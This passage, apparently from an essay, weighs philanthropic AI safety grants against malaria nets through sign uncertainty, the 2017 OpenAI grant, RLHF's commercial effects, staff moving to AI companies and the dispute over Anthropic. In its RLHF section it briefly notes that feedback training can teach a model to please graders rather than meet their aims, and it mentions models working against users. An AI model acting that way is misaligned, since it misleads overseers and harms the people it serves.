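Defenders reply that health came first. GiveWell began in 2007, eight years before Open Philanthropy's first AI funding. In 2018 Karnofsky wrote that over more than three years he had come to put substantially more weight on the long-term future, though his intuitions still leaned the other way. Whatever the founders of other organisations intended, this history does not look like that of a funder that chose malaria nets in order to pay for AI later.

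They also cite Coefficient Giving's belief, based on GiveWell's estimates, that the money it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations before the July 2026 increase has saved over 100,000 lives. The figure comes from models, but even if it were several times too high, the grants would have done far more than improve anyone's reputation.

A critic can accept all of this, as Gleiberman accepts that the movement's members are sincere, and still say that the health grants provide cover for AI spending. She describes a 2015 debate in which Giles Fraser called MacAskill a saint before criticising him. Fraser's admiration did not depend on MacAskill's motives. Similarly, if an AI policy group enjoys goodwill because its main donor is known for saving children, that goodwill would not depend on the donor's motives. Donors cannot prevent people from mistakenly counting the health grants in favour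 of the AI grants, but they can make the mistake less tempting by defending the AI grants on their own evidence and by not citing the lives saved from malaria when someone questions those grants.

The association can also hurt the health charities. The economist John Quiggin argued in *In defence of effective altruism* (2023) that the case for giving aid effectively is no weaker because disreputable people support it, but he noted that Bankman-Fried and Silicon Valley culture had put many people off. If funding bed nets improves the reputation of AI grants, a scandal over those grants could also damage the reputation of bed net charities, and families in malarial countries would be harmed if donors left.

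## AI safety grants that may have done harm

An AI safety grant can do more harm than an unused malaria net, which only wastes a few dollars. The grant might strengthen a company that is building dangerous systems, pay for research that makes those systems easier to sell, or train people who later speed up the technology's development. Funders often can't tell whether such a grant made the world safer or more dangerous. This "sign uncertainty" is the basis of an argument for capping AI budgets, on the grounds that spending more would only make the gamble bigger.

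### What a chance of backfiring costs

Suppose that $1 billion of AI grants has a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.002 points, less than the roughly 0.003 points needed for $1 billion to match Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants. If the grants instead had a 40% chance of having no effect, the expected reduction would be 0.006 points, about twice the amount needed.

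To meet the funding bar, a grant would need about a 66% chance of helping. No grantmaker can reliably distinguish a 60% chance from a 66% chance in a field like AI safety.

A long-termist would judge the same programme differently. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, cutting the risk by 0.002 percentage points saves two billion lives in expectation, far more than nets could. But if the chances of helping and harming were reversed, the programme would lose two billion lives in expectation. A large future magnifies harm as much as benefit, so long-termists need to be confident that the chance of helping is above one half.

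Rethink Priorities' model includes a chance that a project does harm. The gap between its safer and riskier projects implies that a backfire does about a third as much damage as a success does good. If the damage equaled the good, the project with a 55% chance of helping would save about 22 years of healthy life per $1,000, barely more than bed nets do, instead of 88.

A funder who takes these risks seriously could respond in several ways:

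- Fund less AI work, if the whole programme does less good than the money would do elsewhere. On the 60–40 figures, a near-termist should drop it.
- Fund different AI work, if some grants are much likelier to backfire than others. Suppose half of the $1 billion has a 90% chance of helping and the other half has a 30% chance. Dropping the worse half doubles the expected cut, to 0.004 points, at half the cost.
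- Cap the total, if harm becomes likelier or more severe as spending grows.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, which it expected to provide the main benefit.

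Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with OpenAI, one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and had top researchers. If such AI came within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only worked on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy would consider renewing the grant after three years if OpenAI seemed to be reducing AI risk, or if Karnofsky's involvement was helping it do so.

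The write-up disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI development.

Critics objected almost at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that it mainly gained an endorsement from a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

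Karnofsky held a prominent position at OpenAI as one of the few board members it listed after Elon Musk left the board in early 2018. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario and Daniela Amodei then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, a competitor. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, gave up his seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

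In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Toner, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. That weekend, one person discussing the grant online thought it might prove either a major blunder or one of the best decisions anyone ever made. Altman was back within days, and Toner lost her seat. By December, when *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him* (Mollman, 2023) reported on his reflections, the people most willing to restrain him had lost much of their power.

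Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force "highly debatable". One forum user recalled Ajeya Cotra saying that the board seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing. If so, outsiders weighing the grant's harms against its benefits don't know about some of the benefits.

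The money itself probably made little difference to whether OpenAI succeeded. A forum commenter who wrote as someone involved in the grant had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, and saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit arm sooner, or that its other backers would have given more. The commenter also hoped that the grant had slowed things down.

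Another commenter replied that research depends on luck as well as money. In their analogy, OpenAI paid $1 million for each draw from an urn in which one ball in a hundred was a breakthrough. If it could already afford 100 draws, another $30 million would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. If it could afford 1,000 draws, the extra money would barely change that chance. In this analogy, the harm depends on how much other funding OpenAI could have found, and its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges.

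Hoffman's endorsement is harder to assess. If the grant led people who worried about AI risk to join OpenAI, their labour may have mattered much more than $30 million. One commenter who favoured the grant guessed that such people's work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, although most of them had not joined because of the grant. The commenter thought their presence was probably still good on balance, because they gained influence and did safety work.

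People also disagree about how to trade speed against safety. One participant would gladly have sped up the race by 0.001% to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Another thought a 0.1% speed-up would probably do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was unsure enough to change their mind. Even a full record of what Karnofsky did on the board would not settle that disagreement.

### Safety research that made models more useful

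Three months after the grant, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training AI from human preferences. A person picks the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to act in ways that model predicts people will prefer. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that would be hard to write as a formula.

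The method was meant to help developers convey what they want, which is a central problem in alignment. It also proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Late that year OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success set off a race among technology companies.

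In a January 2023 essay, Christiano considered how much harm reinforcement learning from human feedback had done. He thought that it did not yet matter much to companies' profits and that simpler techniques, such as training models to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. Other researchers had also trained software from human ratings years earlier. Companies would therefore probably have made chatbots pleasant to use anyway. It is much less certain how much later they would have done so, and a few months might matter if transformative AI is close.

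Training with human feedback can also teach a model to please its graders instead of doing what they want. Christiano warned about this sort of failure at the Hinton Lectures. But a company that had never used human feedback would still have needed some way to direct its models, and it might have chosen a worse one.

A funder can reduce this kind of harm by favoring work that is less likely to make a product more attractive. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, and methods for catching a model that works against its users, seem safer in this respect than research on following instructions. The distinction is imperfect because companies can sell a system more widely once they know how to contain it. That is good when the containment works, but a method that only appears to work could lead companies to spread a dangerous system.

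### People who move to AI companies

Training grants have sent many people into the AI industry. Coefficient Giving says MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. It counts this among the programme's successes, but a critic could count it as a harm. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to these companies.

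Safety staff can help a company compete even if they never work on making its models more capable. When Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety could become an important advantage in recruiting. If so, respected safety researchers may help a company hire other engineers.

Leike's departure also shows how little influence such staff may have. In 2023 OpenAI promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Some people took this as proof that the 2017 grant had succeeded. One forum commenter pointed out that computing power was growing about fourfold a year, and that at that pace the promised amount would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 total. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the promise.

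Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, took most of these concerns seriously. He wrote that staff at an AI company may absorb their colleagues' views, acquire a financial interest in the company's success or become less willing to criticise it, and that outsiders may take the decision to join as an endorsement. He agreed that too many safety researchers were gathering at Anthropic, and admitted he was adding to the problem. One person who had tried to count guessed that about 55% of the field's talent worked there, though another doubted it.

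He thought he could still do more good inside Anthropic. He planned to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and he thought his philosophical background suited him to this work. He also negotiated in advance the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there.

The effect of a MATS graduate taking a job at an AI company depends on who would otherwise have been hired. If it would have been an equally able engineer with no interest in safety, the graduate adds little speed and may add some caution. If the company would have struggled to fill the post, the graduate may speed up its work. Surveys of hiring managers could help establish which is more likely, but they would not measure the effect on the company's reputation.

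Coefficient Giving has started to draw people away from leading AI companies. It says many people, especially staff at those companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects, and it has launched a programme called Project Tailwind to find and fund them. It also encourages grantees to consider higher salaries so they can compete for talent. Both measures cost more money, so a larger AI budget might reduce the harm in this case.

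### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build an AI company that took safety more seriously. Anthropic now makes some of the world's most capable models, and critics see this as evidence that the strategy increases the danger.

In November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public protest. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concludes that the company is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to consolidate power. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026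 and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The signatories include safety researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. That range is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but weaker evidence that the company raises the risk of extinction, because an accelerationist and a safety researcher can object to it for opposite reasons.

Geoffrey Irving signed as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The donors' Anthropic holdings evidently did not stop Coefficient Giving from funding someone willing to attack the company in public, although Irving signed after it had approved the grant.

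Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". He argues that by staying at the frontier, the company can show that AI can be built responsibly and so raise standards across the industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in which he lists decisions that cost the company money, including its support for a California safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

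Calvin pointed to $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei regards these as ordinary business for a company at the frontier. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, such as a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the danger requires.

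MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. But the ranking cannot show whether the other companies would have been slower, or even more careless, without Anthropic as a competitor.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the company would achieve little by withdrawing. In his view, too many of its competitors don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, and they would welcome a better chance of winning. Carlsmith also feels worse when he imagines a world without Anthropic, but he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

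Some evidence supports Amodei's theory. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. But if Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments makes it easier for rivals to do the same, its position at the frontier will have spread weaker standards as well as stronger ones.

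Anthropic's record is only indirect evidence about grants, because the company raised its capital from investors. Its main connection to grants is through the people whom philanthropists trained, employed or advised. A funder who thinks Anthropic is harmful should stop steering graduates towards it, but would still have good reason to fund independent evaluators or university research.

### Effects nobody can foresee

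Philosophers have studied a more general version of sign uncertainty. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) starts from the fact that even trivial acts have enormous unforeseeable effects. Helping someone cross the road may delay a driver for a few seconds, and so change which child the driver later conceives and everything that child does. Greaves thinks this need not trouble anyone deciding whether to help, because there is no more reason to expect a terrible result from helping than from walking on, so the possibilities cancel out.

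In cases of what Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons to expect an act to improve the long-run future, substantial reasons to expect it to worsen it, and no clear way to weigh them, so the possible effects cannot be assumed to cancel out. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a good example, since it came with a board seat that offered influence over safety, but the endorsement may have helped the company grow.

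A funder in this position may be unable to settle on a single probability. If the chance that $1 billion helps could reasonably be anything from 40% to 70%, the expected effect in the earlier example ranges from raising the risk by 0.002 points to lowering it by 0.004. The funder then can't use expected value to decide whether to spend the money without picking a number from the range, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

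People also cannot list all the possible outcomes of an action, a problem known as unawareness. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that anyone who cares impartially about all consequences should therefore often suspend judgement about whether an action is better than the alternatives. A careful funder in 2017 might have predicted that OpenAI would grow quickly, but is much less likely to have predicted that two people named in the grant's disclosures would found OpenAI's main rival, or that the board would dismiss the chief executive and lose the dispute that followed.

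These arguments don't justify moving the money to malaria nets, because nets have unknown long-run effects too. Greaves uses malaria charities as an example. The children they save will work, consume and have children of their own, and changes in population could be good or bad for later generations. Some survivors will eat factory-farmed meat. Faster economic growth might make countries more stable, or might bring dangerous technology sooner. Greaves has since expressed some sympathy for trying to improve the long run directly, rather than trusting that the known benefits of nets outweigh everything else.

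The reply works only for long-termists, who have to count these distant effects for every cause. Near-termists can set aside what happens after a few decades, and trials show that nets prevent children from dying in the meantime. For AI grants, the doubt is about the main intended effect, a lower risk of catastrophe within those same decades. Sign uncertainty is therefore a better argument for choosing nets over AI if the donor cares mostly about people alive today.

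### When the risk of harm would justify a cap

A constant chance of backfiring never justifies a cap on spending on its own. In the next table, each $1 billion of grants either lowers or raises the risk of extinction by 0.01 points. The chance of lowering it is always 60% in one programme, while in the other it starts at 80% and falls as spending grows.

| Total spending | Expected cut in risk, chance constant at 60% | Chance that the latest $1 billion helps, if it falls | Expected cut in risk, chance falling |
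|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.002 points | 80% | 0.006 points |
| $2 billion | 0.004 points | 60% | 0.008 points |
| $3 billion | 0.006 points | 40% | 0.006 points |
| $4 billion | 0.008 points | 20% | None |

At $3 billion, both programmes have an average chance of helping of 60% and an expected cut of 0.006 points. Yet a long-termist should keep expanding the programme whose chance of helping stays constant, and should have stopped the other at $2 billion. To justify a cap, critics need to show that later grants are worse than earlier ones, which they cannot do by listing past mistakes. Diminishing returns make later grants less useful, but not harmful.

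Giving extra weight to harm doesn't produce a cap either. If a donor counts harm as twice as bad as an equal amount of good, the value of the 60–40 programme is 0.006 − 0.008, which is negative at any size, so that donor should fund none of it.

Later grants may be worse because a funder picks the safest and most promising projects first. Scrutiny may also weaken as a budget grows. Coefficient Giving has cut steps from its approval process this year while making far larger grants, so it might now miss mistakes that an extra reviewer would have caught. However, its most disputed AI grant dates from 2017, when its AI budget was tiny and its executive director was personally involved. Berger also writes that many of its best grants came from recruiting a founder or helping to start an organisation. If more staff can create good opportunities like these, a bigger budget need not lead to worse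 grants.

One funder's dominance is a more convincing reason for concern. As Coefficient Giving's share of the field grows, more researchers depend on its judgement, and an error in its strategy is more likely to affect all of them at once. People who need its money may also hesitate to point out the error. But this is a reason to limit one funder's share of the field, which could rise or fall regardless of how much that funder spends in total. Coefficient Giving could lower its share without cutting any grants if it persuaded independent donors to enter the field.

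Larger budgets may also provoke opposition. In 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The industry would probably have organised against strict laws anyway, but a wealthy foundation that funds many of the opposing policy groups is an easy target. This risk comes mainly from policy and advocacy grants, so a funder worried about it could limit those grants and keep expanding technical research.
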